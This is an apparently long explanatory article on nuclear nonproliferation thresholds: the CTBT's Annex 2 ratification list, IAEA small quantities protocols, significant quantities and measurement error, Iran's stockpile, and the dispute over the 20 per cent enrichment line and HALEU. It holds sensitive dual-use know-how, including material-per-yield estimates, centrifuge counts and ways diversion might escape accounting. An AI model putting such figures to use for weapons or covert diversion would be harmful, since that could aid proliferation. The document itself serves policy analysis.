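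Article XIV provides that the treaty takes effect 180 days after all the states in Annex 2 have ratified it. To be on that list, a state had to meet two conditions:

- It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996, and formally took part in the 1996 session.
- It appeared in the IAEA's list of power reactors from April 1996 or its list of research reactors from December 1995.

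The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. These states were members of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in its 1996 session, and they appeared on International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists of states with power or research reactors. A reactor is a rough sign of nuclear capacity, since it produces plutonium and running one trains specialists, and using published lists left little room for dispute about which states had one. But the reactor criterion did not distinguish large programmes from small ones. Colombia and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) are on the treaty's list because of small research reactors. The Czech Republic, Lithuania and Kazakhstan had power reactors but were not members of the Conference, so the treaty can enter into force without their ratification, even though Kazakhstan also had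 the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site.

Annex 2 then named the states that met the criterion, so the list does not change when a state closes its last reactor or builds its first. The United Arab Emirates and Belarus both started up power reactors in 2020, and neither is in Annex 2. The list reflects capacity in the mid-1990s and, like the class of nuclear-weapon states, has been closed since then.

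The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in Annex 2 ratify it, which gave each of them a veto whatever its capacity. Colombia, listed because of its small reactor, had as much power to hold up the treaty as the nuclear-armed United States until it ratified in 2008. In 1996 India objected strongly that other states could not make the treaty depend on its ratification after it had refused to join, and it blocked agreement in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority with Annex 2 unchanged.

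Nine of the 44 ratifications that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs to enter into force are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. Its withdrawal raised the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine. Seven of the nine states have nuclear weapons. More than 170 states have ratified, but the treaty cannot enter into force until all nine do. The NPT needed ratification by only its three depositary governments and forty other states.

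States cannot easily change the list of countries that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it enters into force. Under Article VII, they can propose amendments only after entry into force, so they cannot use that procedure to remove a country whose missing ratification is blocking the treaty. Article XIV lets the ratifying states hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but does not let them waive a missing one. A preparatory organisation already runs most of the treaty's worldwide network of monitoring stations, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

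One argument for the strict rule is that a test ban without India, Pakistan or the United States would have bound many states that could not test while leaving those most able to test unrestricted. The negotiators chose full coverage of the capable states over an early start, but the treaty still lacks that coverage and has not entered into force. A shorter list would not have solved the problem by itself, since most of the missing ratifications are from the states the negotiators most wanted to include.

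### Relief for states with little nuclear material

A comprehensive safeguards agreement follows a model text, INFCIRC/153. Part I contains the basic undertakings, and Part II contains the procedures, including those for records, reports, design information and inspections. Many NPT members have no reactor and only small amounts of nuclear material, for instance in laboratories or hospitals. Carrying out all of Part II in these states would take effort from the state and the IAEA and give inspectors little information. Since the 1970s the IAEA has offered these states a small quantities protocol, an addition to the agreement that suspends most of Part II.

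The protocol takes its limits from paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153, which lets states ask for small amounts of material to be exempt from safeguards. The limit for plutonium and enriched uranium is one kilogram in total, with enriched uranium counted at less than its full mass. If *m* is the mass of the uranium and *e* is its enrichment as a fraction, it counts as *m* × *e* at 20 per cent enrichment or above, and as *m* × 5*e*² below that. The two formulas give the same value at 20 per cent. Below 20 per cent, the counted amount falls with the square of the enrichment, since low-enriched uranium is much further from use in a weapon.

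| Material | How it counts | Amount that reaches the limit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Full weight | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | Weight × 0.9 | About 1.1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | Weight × 0.2 | 5 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4% | Weight × 0.008 | 125 kg |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium above 0.5% | Full weight | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or below | Full weight | 20 tonnes |
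| Thorium | Full weight | 20 tonnes |

One fresh fuel assembly for a large power reactor contains roughly half a tonne of uranium. At 4 per cent enrichment, that counts as 4 kg, which puts a state well over the limit. The plutonium limit is an eighth of the IAEA's significant quantity, so a state should lose its exemption long before it has enough for a bomb.

Under the original standard text, a state also lost the exemption when it had nuclear material in a facility, such as a reactor or an enrichment plant. It had to notify the agency six months before the material arrived. While exempt, it did not have to submit an initial report on its material, and inspectors had no practical way to check that its holdings were below the limits. A state could therefore build a reactor and stay exempt until it brought in the fuel.

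In September 2005 the IAEA Board of Governors concluded that the small quantities protocol, in its existing form, was a weakness in the safeguards system and revised the standard text. A state no longer qualifies once it has a facility or decides to build one, and that decision can come years before fuel arrives. States that do qualify must submit an initial report, tell the agency as soon as they decide to build a facility, and accept inspections. The new terms bind a state with an older protocol only after it agrees to them in an exchange of letters with the agency. Roughly a hundred states have a protocol, and most have accepted the revision.

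Saudi Arabia signed its agreement in June 2005, three months before the change, and kept the original terms. In 2018 it began building a small Argentine-supplied research reactor in Riyadh, with a thermal power of about 30 kilowatts. The revised text would have ended the exemption when Saudi Arabia decided to build, but the original let it keep the exemption until shortly before fuelling. The IAEA's director general urged the government to give up the protocol, especially because it also planned to build large power reactors. The energy minister announced in September 2023 that Saudi Arabia would do so. It made the formal request in 2024, and the protocol ended on 31 December of that year.

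Saudi Arabia took on heavier safeguards duties because its nuclear programme was growing. No other state had to vote on this, because the small quantities protocol itself sets the limits and the facility test. A change to the IAEA Board or to Annex 2 of the CTBT would have needed a vote. Saudi Arabia also had good reason to accept the heavier duties, because it needed foreign suppliers for its reactors and Article III(2) of the NPT bars them from providing fuel without safeguards. A state that wanted to hide a programme would have reason to stay under the protocol.

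### How a crossing becomes known

The state is the main source of information about whether it has crossed a limit. Since 1974, the IAEA has had a system for states to notify it of exports and imports of nuclear material, so it can compare a state's reports with those of exporters. This works best for material that a state buys openly. It would not reveal plutonium that a state had separated in secret or uranium that it had mined and processed at home.

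A facility is harder to hide than a kilogram of nuclear material. Commercial satellite images showed the Riyadh reactor under construction, and the Saudi and Argentine authorities had been open about it. The revised facility test therefore gives better early warning than the quantity limits do, although it depends on identifying the building correctly and on the government admitting its decision to build. Inspectors can visit if the state has accepted the revised text. A minority of states still have the 1974 terms, which give the agency no routine right to check even when it strongly suspects that a state has crossed the threshold.

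## A quantity of material as the criterion: the IAEA significant quantity

Once a state has more nuclear material than a small quantities protocol allows, IAEA inspectors visit regularly. The agency uses the significant quantity (SQ) as the size of loss they should be able to detect. An SQ is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The values in the 2022 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and manufacturing.

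| Material | Class | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium with less than 80% plutonium-238 | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| High enriched uranium (HEU), 20% uranium-235 or more | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low enriched uranium (LEU), under 20% | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | Indirect-use | 10 tonnes |
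| Depleted uranium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes |

For enriched uranium, the value is the mass of uranium-235 alone. One SQ of HEU is therefore about 27 kg of uranium at 93.5 per cent enrichment, but 125 kg at 20 per cent. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 71 kg of uranium-235, close to the LEU value. Thorium is on the list because it turns into uranium-233 in a reactor.

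### What the number does not mean

A critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions. For a bare sphere it is roughly 50 kg of weapon-grade uranium or 10 kg of plutonium-239, both more than the SQ. Surrounding the sphere with a shell that reflects neutrons back into it lowers the critical mass, as does compressing it with explosives. Critical mass falls with the square of density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter. The critical mass therefore depends on the weapon's design, which inspectors cannot know in advance.

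An SQ is not the minimum amount needed for a bomb either. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) objects to describing it that way, or even as the approximate amount needed for a weapon. The Hiroshima bomb, a simple design that fired one piece of uranium into another, contained about 64 kg of HEU, which is more than one SQ, while the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, which is less than one.

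An SQ does not classify states either. Japan is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, though it owns many tonnes of separated plutonium, equal to thousands of SQs. Some analysts have used the SQ as a political threshold. *A Nuanced Approach to Nuclear Weapons Analysis* (2010), a response to an article by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, discusses whether a state with one SQ counts as a de facto nuclear-weapon state before any test. Hymans stressed the limits of sorting states by whether they have an SQ, and the response agrees with his conclusion. A state may have the material without a working design, or without any wish to build a weapon.

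### From a treaty phrase to an inspection schedule

The NPT requires safeguards but gives no quantities. A committee of the IAEA's Board of Governors negotiated the model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, between April 1970 and March 1971 (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019, *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*). Under paragraph 28, the objective of safeguards is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear ..." from peaceful activities, and deterrence of such diversion through the risk of early detection. The paragraph does not define "timely" or "significant".

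The IAEA gave the job of setting the significant quantity to its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group spent several years working on numbers for four terms: the quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detecting a diversion and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 it proposed values for all four as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms. The first Safeguards Glossary, in 1980, already gave 25 kg for HEU and 75 kg for LEU.

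The time allowed for detection depends on the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn diverted material into metal bomb parts. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, practised by making dummy parts from substitute materials, and finished and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. It excludes the time needed to move the material and assemble the device. The detection goals in the table come from an earlier edition of the Glossary, which Cochran quotes.

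| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, fresh mixed fuel or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| LEU, natural or depleted uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

Irradiated fuel gets a longer time because it is intensely radioactive and the state would first have to extract the plutonium or uranium from it. Indirect-use material gets the longest because it needs extra steps.

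Under the IAEA's older inspection criteria, these numbers set two goals for each plant. The quantity goal is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more over an accounting period, usually a year, including by removing a little at a time (protracted diversion). The timeliness goal calls for more frequent checks to rule out abrupt diversion, in which an SQ is removed all at once. A store of fresh plutonium fuel would need a check about once a month as well as a full yearly account.

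Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, writes that in practice the agency gives the quantity goal more weight than the timeliness goal when it evaluates results. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from member states make inspections less frequent than the detection goals imply. The IAEA may also accept longer detection times in states that it has concluded have no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

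The SQ remained in use after the agency moved to plans for individual states. Inspectors now analyse acquisition paths, the steps by which a state could obtain one SQ in metal form. For example, a state could divert spent fuel from a declared store, reprocess it secretly in a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The agency then sets targets, such as the probability of detecting the loss of one SQ within a given period, and chooses its inspections to meet them.

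### One quantity of LEU, three of HEU

The SQ for LEU is three times that for HEU, although both are measured in uranium-235. Cochran tests this difference with 375 kg of uranium at 20 per cent enrichment, which contains 375 × 0.20 = 75 kg of uranium-235. That is one SQ if the enrichment is just below 20 per cent, so that the material still counts as LEU.

An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. Since the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the amount of product follows from the enrichment of the three streams:

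*P* = *F* × (*x*F − *x*T) / (*x*P − *x*T)

Here *F* is the mass of feed, *P* the mass of product, and *x*F, *x*P and *x*T are the enrichments of feed, product and tails. With feed at 20 per cent, product at 93.5 per cent and tails at 0.2 per cent, *P* = 375 × 0.198 / 0.933, or about 79.6 kg. With tails at 0.3 per cent it is about 79.3 kg. The product contains just over 74 kg of uranium-235, or about three SQs of HEU. A state that diverted one SQ of LEU could therefore have enough HEU for about three nuclear explosive devices, if one SQ is taken as enough for one.

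Enrichment would have to waste two-thirds of the uranium-235 to justify the higher value, and a plant wastes that much only if its operator is in a hurry. One SQ of ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 4 per cent, is 1,875 kg of uranium. If the operator leaves 2 per cent uranium-235 in the tails to save time or machines, this yields about 41 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or about one and a half SQs. Careful enrichment, with 0.25 per cent in the tails, yields about 75 kg.

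Time is a better reason for treating LEU more leniently, since the IAEA allows 3 to 12 months for converting it, against weeks for HEU. But the longer detection goal already reflects this, so the agency in effect gives LEU credit for the same difficulty twice. (Whether 20 per cent is the right place to divide LEU from HEU is a separate dispute.)

### Iran's stockpile in significant quantities

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. The agency calculated the rest from plant operating records and information Iran provided.

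At 60 per cent, 440.9 kg of uranium contains 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 SQs (264.5 / 25). The verified part alone comes to 10.4. About 42 kg of uranium at 60 per cent makes one SQ (25 / 0.6). The SQ counts are upper limits because the agency reports enrichment "up to" each level. The same is true of counts for the rest of the uranium that Iran held as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use.

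| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 if counted as HEU, 0.5 if LEU |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

The director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the 60 per cent stock is enough for as many as ten bombs, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The calculation above gives nearly the same number, but it does not account for further enrichment. If Iran enriched the material to 90 per cent and left tails at 20 per cent, it would have about 252 kg of product, or 9 SQs.

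The figure for June 2025 is the last one the agency could check. Uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60 per cent is a compound of HEU, so the conversion time is one to three weeks and the detection goal is one month. By 13 November 2026, seventeen months after June 2025, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant, but Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that they had not reached any other facility. The agency said it could not conclude that no diversion had taken place.

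The uncertainty extends to new production. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due to visit the next day. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, but they cannot show how many kilograms the vehicles carry.

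Iran's legal position did not change when its HEU stockpile passed one SQ, or ten. The NPT sets no limit on how much HEU a non-nuclear-weapon state may hold under safeguards, although Security Council resolutions separately require Iran to suspend enrichment. The size of the stockpile explains why governments were alarmed, but the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 for non-compliance with its reporting obligations.

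### When measurement error exceeds the threshold

At most reactors, inspectors can count fuel assemblies, each a sealed object with a serial number. In plants that handle nuclear material as liquid, powder or gas, they have to measure it. INFCIRC/153 makes accounting the main safeguards measure and asks the agency to state, for each area of a plant, how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. The calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking:

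material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is almost never zero, even when the plant's operator is honest. Weighing, sampling and chemical analysis have errors, and some material sticks to pipes. A positive result may mean theft, measurement error or both. Inspectors therefore compare it with the uncertainty of the whole calculation, usually expressed as a standard deviation, σ.

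Suppose inspectors want at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real loss. If measurement errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they should raise the alarm when the unaccounted amount exceeds 1.65σ. A loss must be another 1.65σ above that threshold to be detected 95 per cent of the time, so the smallest loss they can reliably detect is about 3.3σ. For them to detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium this reliably, σ must be no more than about 2.4 kg.

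Large reprocessing plants fall far short of this, because measurement error grows with throughput while an SQ stays at 8 kg. Cochran puts the usual difference between recorded and measured stocks at 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1 per cent plutonium, so a pilot plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes a year handles 800 kg of plutonium, and the difference is 4 to 8 kg, or half to one SQ. A commercial plant ten times as large handles 8,000 kg, and the difference is 40 to 80 kg, or 5 to 10 SQs. To bring σ down to 2.4 kg, its operators would have to account for the plutonium to within about 0.03 per cent.

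Measurement of nuclear material has improved since the 1970s, when the IAEA set standards for the overall uncertainty expected at each type of plant. The agency has never revised those standards, according to its *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), so they reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago. Since 1993 the agency has also published target values for particular instruments and methods, which it updates using more than thirty years of paired measurements by operators and inspectors. Laboratories should be able to meet these targets in normal conditions, but the targets are not regulations.

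Plants can also balance their accounts more often. In the commercial plant above, one month's throughput is about 670 kg of plutonium, and 0.5 to 1 per cent of that is 3 to 7 kg. Monthly balancing makes a sudden loss of 8 kg easier to notice, but it helps less against someone who takes 700 grams a month. Random errors partly cancel out over a year, but the errors from a scale that always reads slightly high add up.

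For these reasons INFCIRC/153 supplements accounting with containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras. A thief in a large plant has to get the plutonium past these as well as hide the loss in the accounts, so a measurement error of ten SQs does not mean that ten SQs could leave unnoticed. Because of such errors, though, inspectors cannot rely on the quantity alone at the plants that handle the most plutonium. Cochran is less confident in the other measures and thinks a state with a large declared plant could divert one SQ in about a month without detection, unless somebody informed on it.

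### Are the values too high?

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group where Cochran worked, made the best-known challenge to the numbers. It argued that the direct-use values were technically indefensible and should be about eight times lower, or 1 kg of plutonium and about 3 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. It based this on estimates of how much material a weapon needs at different yields (the energy released, here in kilotons, or thousands of tonnes of TNT) and levels of technical skill.

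| Yield | Plutonium: low skill | Plutonium: high skill | HEU: low skill | HEU: high skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 kg | 1 kg | 8 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 5 kilotons | 4 kg | 1.5 kg | 11 kg | 3.5 kg |
| 10 kilotons | 5 kg | 2 kg | 13 kg | 4 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 kg | 3 kg | 16 kg | 5 kg |

The factor of eight applies to the most skilled designer making the smallest weapon in the table. An inexperienced state that wanted 20 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, would need 6 kg of plutonium, and 8 kg is not far above that once the state allows for losses. Much of the dispute is therefore about which bomb-maker the IAEA should plan for. The figures are NRDC's estimates, made without access to the classified designs that could show whether they are right.

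The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA value. Moore attributes the difference to different assumptions about the adversary. This is reasonable, since the department guards its own weapons material and has to consider what a capable thief could do with it, while the IAEA mostly watches states that would be building their first device. But the IAEA's definition refers to the amount at which it cannot exclude a bomb, which calls for a cautious figure. If 4 kg is enough for some designers, it is hard to see how the agency can exclude a bomb made from 5 kg. The IAEA values fit a description such as "enough for a first device of an early design, including losses" better than they fit the official definition.

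The values could also be revised material by material instead of cut uniformly. Moore cites a 2016 review by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko, who compared the values across materials and with the categories that national regulators use. They concluded that the current values may be too loose for some materials and needlessly strict for others. If so, the agency could tighten some controls and save effort elsewhere, which is politically easier than asking for more money. The LEU example above supports their conclusion, because the 75 kg value looks generous even if one accepts 25 kg for HEU.

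### Does the warning come in time?

Lowering the significant quantity would not help much if the warning still came too late. Cochran estimated that Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, made the last of the Hiroshima bomb's uranium parts in nine days or less in July 1945, which supports the IAEA's conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal. But the detection goal for the same material is one month, so a state could finish the parts before the next scheduled check. Even prompt detection would leave little time for the IAEA's staff to report to the Board and for the Board to go to the Security Council.

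He objects to the figure for spent fuel because the time needed depends on what the state already owns. A state with a working reprocessing plant could divert separated plutonium directly, so he thinks the 1 to 3 months should be cut to the 1 to 3 weeks allowed for pure compounds. A state without a plant could build a crude one. He cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that estimated construction would take four to six months and the first 10 kg of plutonium would be ready about a week after start-up.

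For LEU, the hard step is enrichment, and the number of centrifuges needed depends heavily on the starting material. Cochran calculates that a state starting with natural uranium and leaving 0.25 per cent in the tails needs about 2,700 centrifuges of an early Pakistani type to produce 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium in a year. If it starts with fuel at 4 per cent and leaves 2 per cent in the tails, it needs about 450. A plant that small is easy to hide, and a declared enrichment programme gives a state cover for buying the components.

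Cochran concludes that safeguards cannot give timely warning for some materials at any realistic inspection rate. He would therefore forbid non-nuclear-weapon states to hold an SQ of separated plutonium or HEU, or to run enrichment plants or pilot-scale reprocessing plants. This would replace a threshold for inspection with a ban. It would conflict with the NPT bargain, which protects peaceful nuclear energy for all parties, and with INFCIRC/153, which requires safeguards not to hamper a state's economic and technological development. States such as Japan, which have invested heavily in reprocessing, would have to accept a second inequality on top of the one in Article IX(3).

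### The cost of a lower number

The values are formally far easier to change than the definition of a nuclear-weapon state, because they are guidelines that the agency adopted on expert advice and the Glossary that lists them has no legal status. The obstacle is the cost of more frequent inspections. Moore estimates that cutting the plutonium value from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. He calls the IAEA chronically underfunded, so any revision becomes a political argument among the member states that pay for it.

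A simple sampling calculation gives a similar increase within a single inspection. Suppose a store holds 1,000 identical cans with 0.5 kg of plutonium in each. Someone who wants 8 kg has to empty 16 of them. If inspectors open *n* cans at random, the chance that they miss all 16 is about (1 − *n*/1,000)^16, and they need to open about 170 to reduce it to 5 per cent. With a threshold of 4 kg, the thief has to empty only 8 cans, and the inspectors have to open about 310. With NRDC's threshold of 1 kg, the thief has to empty only 2, and the inspectors have to open nearly 800.

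The increase would vary by site. Counting the fuel assemblies at a reactor takes about as long whatever the SQ is, but sites that now hold less than one SQ might need full inspections for the first time. Moore's doubling is best taken as a rough average, particularly since conversion times also determine how often inspectors visit, and a smaller quantity does not necessarily take much less time to convert.

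At a large reprocessing plant, extra visits would not be enough. A threshold of 1 kg would require a σ of about 0.3 kg, but the plant's measurement differences are already in the tens of kilograms. The agency would have to report that it could not meet its goal there, or rely more on cameras and seals. Governments that depend on its assurances have little reason to want it to report that, and neither do the plants' owners. Regulators who set training-compute thresholds for AI models face a related choice, because a lower threshold may bring in more cases than they can check.

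Keeping the current SQ also has a drawback. Moore argues that if a state could divert enough material for a weapon while staying below it, the system has a gap, and that governments should acknowledge the gap and keep reassessing whether the risk justifies a change. The agency could publish, alongside its planning values, the smaller amounts that a skilled designer might need, without doubling inspections.

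## A quality boundary: the 20 per cent line in uranium enrichment

Enriched uranium is LEU below 20 per cent and HEU at 20 per cent or above. The two have different significant quantities, so inspectors classify uranium by quality, meaning its share of uranium-235, before they consider how much of it there is.

### The jump at 20 per cent

Designers who want the most enriched fuel that still counts as LEU usually choose 19.75 per cent. At that enrichment one SQ is about 380 kg of uranium (75 / 0.1975), and the IAEA aims to detect its loss within a year. At 20 per cent one SQ is 125 kg (25 / 0.20), and the IAEA aims to detect the loss of unirradiated material within a month. Raising the enrichment of a 125 kg store by a quarter of a percentage point therefore takes it from a third of an SQ to a whole one.

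Uranium's properties barely change at the 20 per cent line. A bomb needs a chain reaction carried by fast neutrons, and below about 5 or 6 per cent enrichment no amount of uranium metal at normal density can sustain one. Above that level, the mass required falls steadily through 20 per cent and beyond. More highly enriched uranium is also a better starting point for further enrichment, and reaching 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade.

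The dispute over the line concerns high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10 and just under 20 per cent. Some industry sources start the range at 5 per cent, the usual upper limit for today's power reactor fuel.

### The 1954 rule and its lost quantity limit

The line goes back to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civil nuclear technology. In 1954 the National Security Council specified that uranium for small reactors abroad should not be of "weapons quality", but no one had officially determined what that meant. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran both the American weapons programme and civil nuclear work, had to decide. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, a secret draft by its director of reactor development, proposed two rules:

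- Uranium enriched to 10 per cent or less was not of weapons quality in any amount, because information from Los Alamos indicated that it did not suit any practical weapon.
- Uranium between 10 and 20 per cent was not of "weapons significance" as long as one country's total stayed below a cap.

The cap, in kilograms of uranium, was 2 / *C*^1.7, where *C* is the enrichment as a fraction. That comes to 100 kg at 10 per cent and 31 kg at 20 per cent. The director based the cap on a rough estimate of the least material that could yield one kiloton, and added that making a weapon from so little would take "the utmost ingenuity".

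Cost explains the upper limit of 20 per cent better than weapons physics does. A research reactor running on uranium enriched to 20 per cent needed only 20 to 25 per cent more uranium-235 than one running on 93 per cent. At 10 per cent, the reactor might need two or three times as much uranium-235 as at 93 per cent, and might also have to be more powerful and expensive.

The 1954 criterion combined quality with quantity, and only the quality part survived. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), writing in *Science*, trace the change to a study the Commission organised in the mid-1960s. The study led to domestic security rules that exempted any quantity of uranium enriched to below 20 per cent. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, adopted 20 per cent as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium in its physical protection rule.

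The reasons remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest some. Research reactors held little HALEU, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. The industry panel that shaped the Commission's approach also expected plutonium to fuel most future reactors, and plutonium is a much more attractive bomb material.

Exporters did not keep to the 20 per cent limit either. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union courted allies with research reactors fuelled by uranium enriched above 90 per cent. About forty non-nuclear-weapon states received them. Governments revived the limit for new exports after India's 1974 nuclear test. After the attacks of September 2001, fear of nuclear terrorism led the United States and Russia to work together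 to convert the older reactors to fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent.

### The 1977 cable

A recently declassified file shows that American officials had not settled on 20 per cent even when the IAEA was choosing its significant quantities. In a cable of 23 October 1977 setting out the American position on safeguards goals, the State Department proposed 25 kg of uranium-235 as the quantity for "high fissile content" uranium, which it defined as 10 per cent or more, and 75 kg for uranium below that. It would accept a line at 20 per cent instead, but it opposed a separate category for uranium between 10 and 20 per cent.

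The NRC had not cleared the cable, and its staff objected afterwards. Shea and Smith (1978), in *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, told the commissioners that no formal study lay behind the proposed criteria. In the attached comments, the staff recommended 20 per cent, mainly because American domestic rules already used it, and described low fissile content uranium as unusable for a bomb "in any quantity". That description agrees with the 1954 finding for uranium up to 10 per cent, but not for the 10 to 20 per cent range that the staff wanted to put in the same class.

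The file records the views of only one government, so it cannot show why the IAEA chose 20 per cent. It does show that the 25 and 75 kg values were once paired with a lower boundary. If the line were at 10 per cent, one significant quantity of fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent would be 127 kg of uranium instead of 380 kg.

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who co-wrote the *Science* paper with four others, described the cable in a November 2025 article. According to the summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he concluded that reactors fuelled with HALEU urgently need an international review.

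### Could HALEU make a weapon?

Kemp and colleagues estimated the explosive yield of HALEU with a formula from the Manhattan Project. It relates yield to the initial size of the uranium core, to the size at which the expanding core can no longer sustain a chain reaction, and to how fast the reaction grows. The formula's exact constants come from classified tests, so the authors approximated them from unclassified systems and took the other inputs from published data.

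They concluded that uranium enriched above about 12 per cent could make a practical weapon. They estimated that several hundred kilograms to about 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent would give a yield similar to or greater than the Hiroshima bomb's 15 kilotons. A thousand kilograms of uranium metal would form a ball 46 cm across. The complete weapon would be heavy, but they think a plane, van or boat could carry it.

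One technical objection is that uranium-238 emits stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and reduce the yield. The authors answer that reactor-grade plutonium has a far worse version of this problem, and the United States has successfully exploded a device made from it.

These are rough estimates, and the people best placed to check them work with classified data, but other evidence points the same way. J. Carson Mark, who headed the Los Alamos division responsible for weapon design until 1973, told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10 per cent was usable in weapons. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, notes that published reports from American national laboratories describe its direct use in weapons as impractical but not impossible. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard such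 a weapon would be for different builders to make.

Kemp and colleagues proposed limiting power reactor fuel to an enrichment of less than 10 to 12 per cent. They proposed that regulators protect large amounts of richer fuel as Category I material if reactors keep using it. Category I is the strictest security category for nuclear material (unrelated to the MTCR's Category I), and guards at a Category I site must prevent theft. HALEU now reaches only Category II, however much of it a site holds, and the aim there is to detect a theft early.

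Lyman has since proposed a threshold of about 20 kg of contained uranium-235 for the stricter category, or roughly 100 kg of uranium at 19.75 per cent. This is well below the masses in the *Science* article, perhaps because a protection rule needs a margin. The proposal would bring back a quantity test of the kind the Atomic Energy Commission proposed in 1954.

### The industry's reply

The American Nuclear Society (ANS), a professional body, answered in an open letter in September 2024. It mainly argued that existing controls work, since research reactors have used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and the IAEA's safeguards cover the material. It also argued that making an explosive from reactor fuel would be highly complex, and for some fuel types impossible. The ANS wrote that any change to the line should come through the IAEA, because a lower American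 limit would contradict an international consensus.

The safety record of research reactors is reassuring, but it comes from small stocks. Kemp, Lyman and Frank von Hippel made this point in *Science* in January 2025. They added that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security, and that early American studies had previously helped shape international standards.

The history also weakens the appeal to consensus. In 1978 the NRC staff wanted the international line set at 20 per cent to match the domestic one, and the ANS now defends the domestic line because it matches the international one. Both arguments leave open whether 20 per cent is the right number.

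The ANS criticised the authors for treating uranium as weapons-usable merely because it has a finite critical mass. That is not their argument, since they say uranium has a finite critical mass from about 6 per cent enrichment but put the practical limit at 12 per cent. The ANS's criticism of the proposed study is stronger, because the authors asked for a fresh review by the weapons laboratories while stating that a key outcome should be a lower limit.

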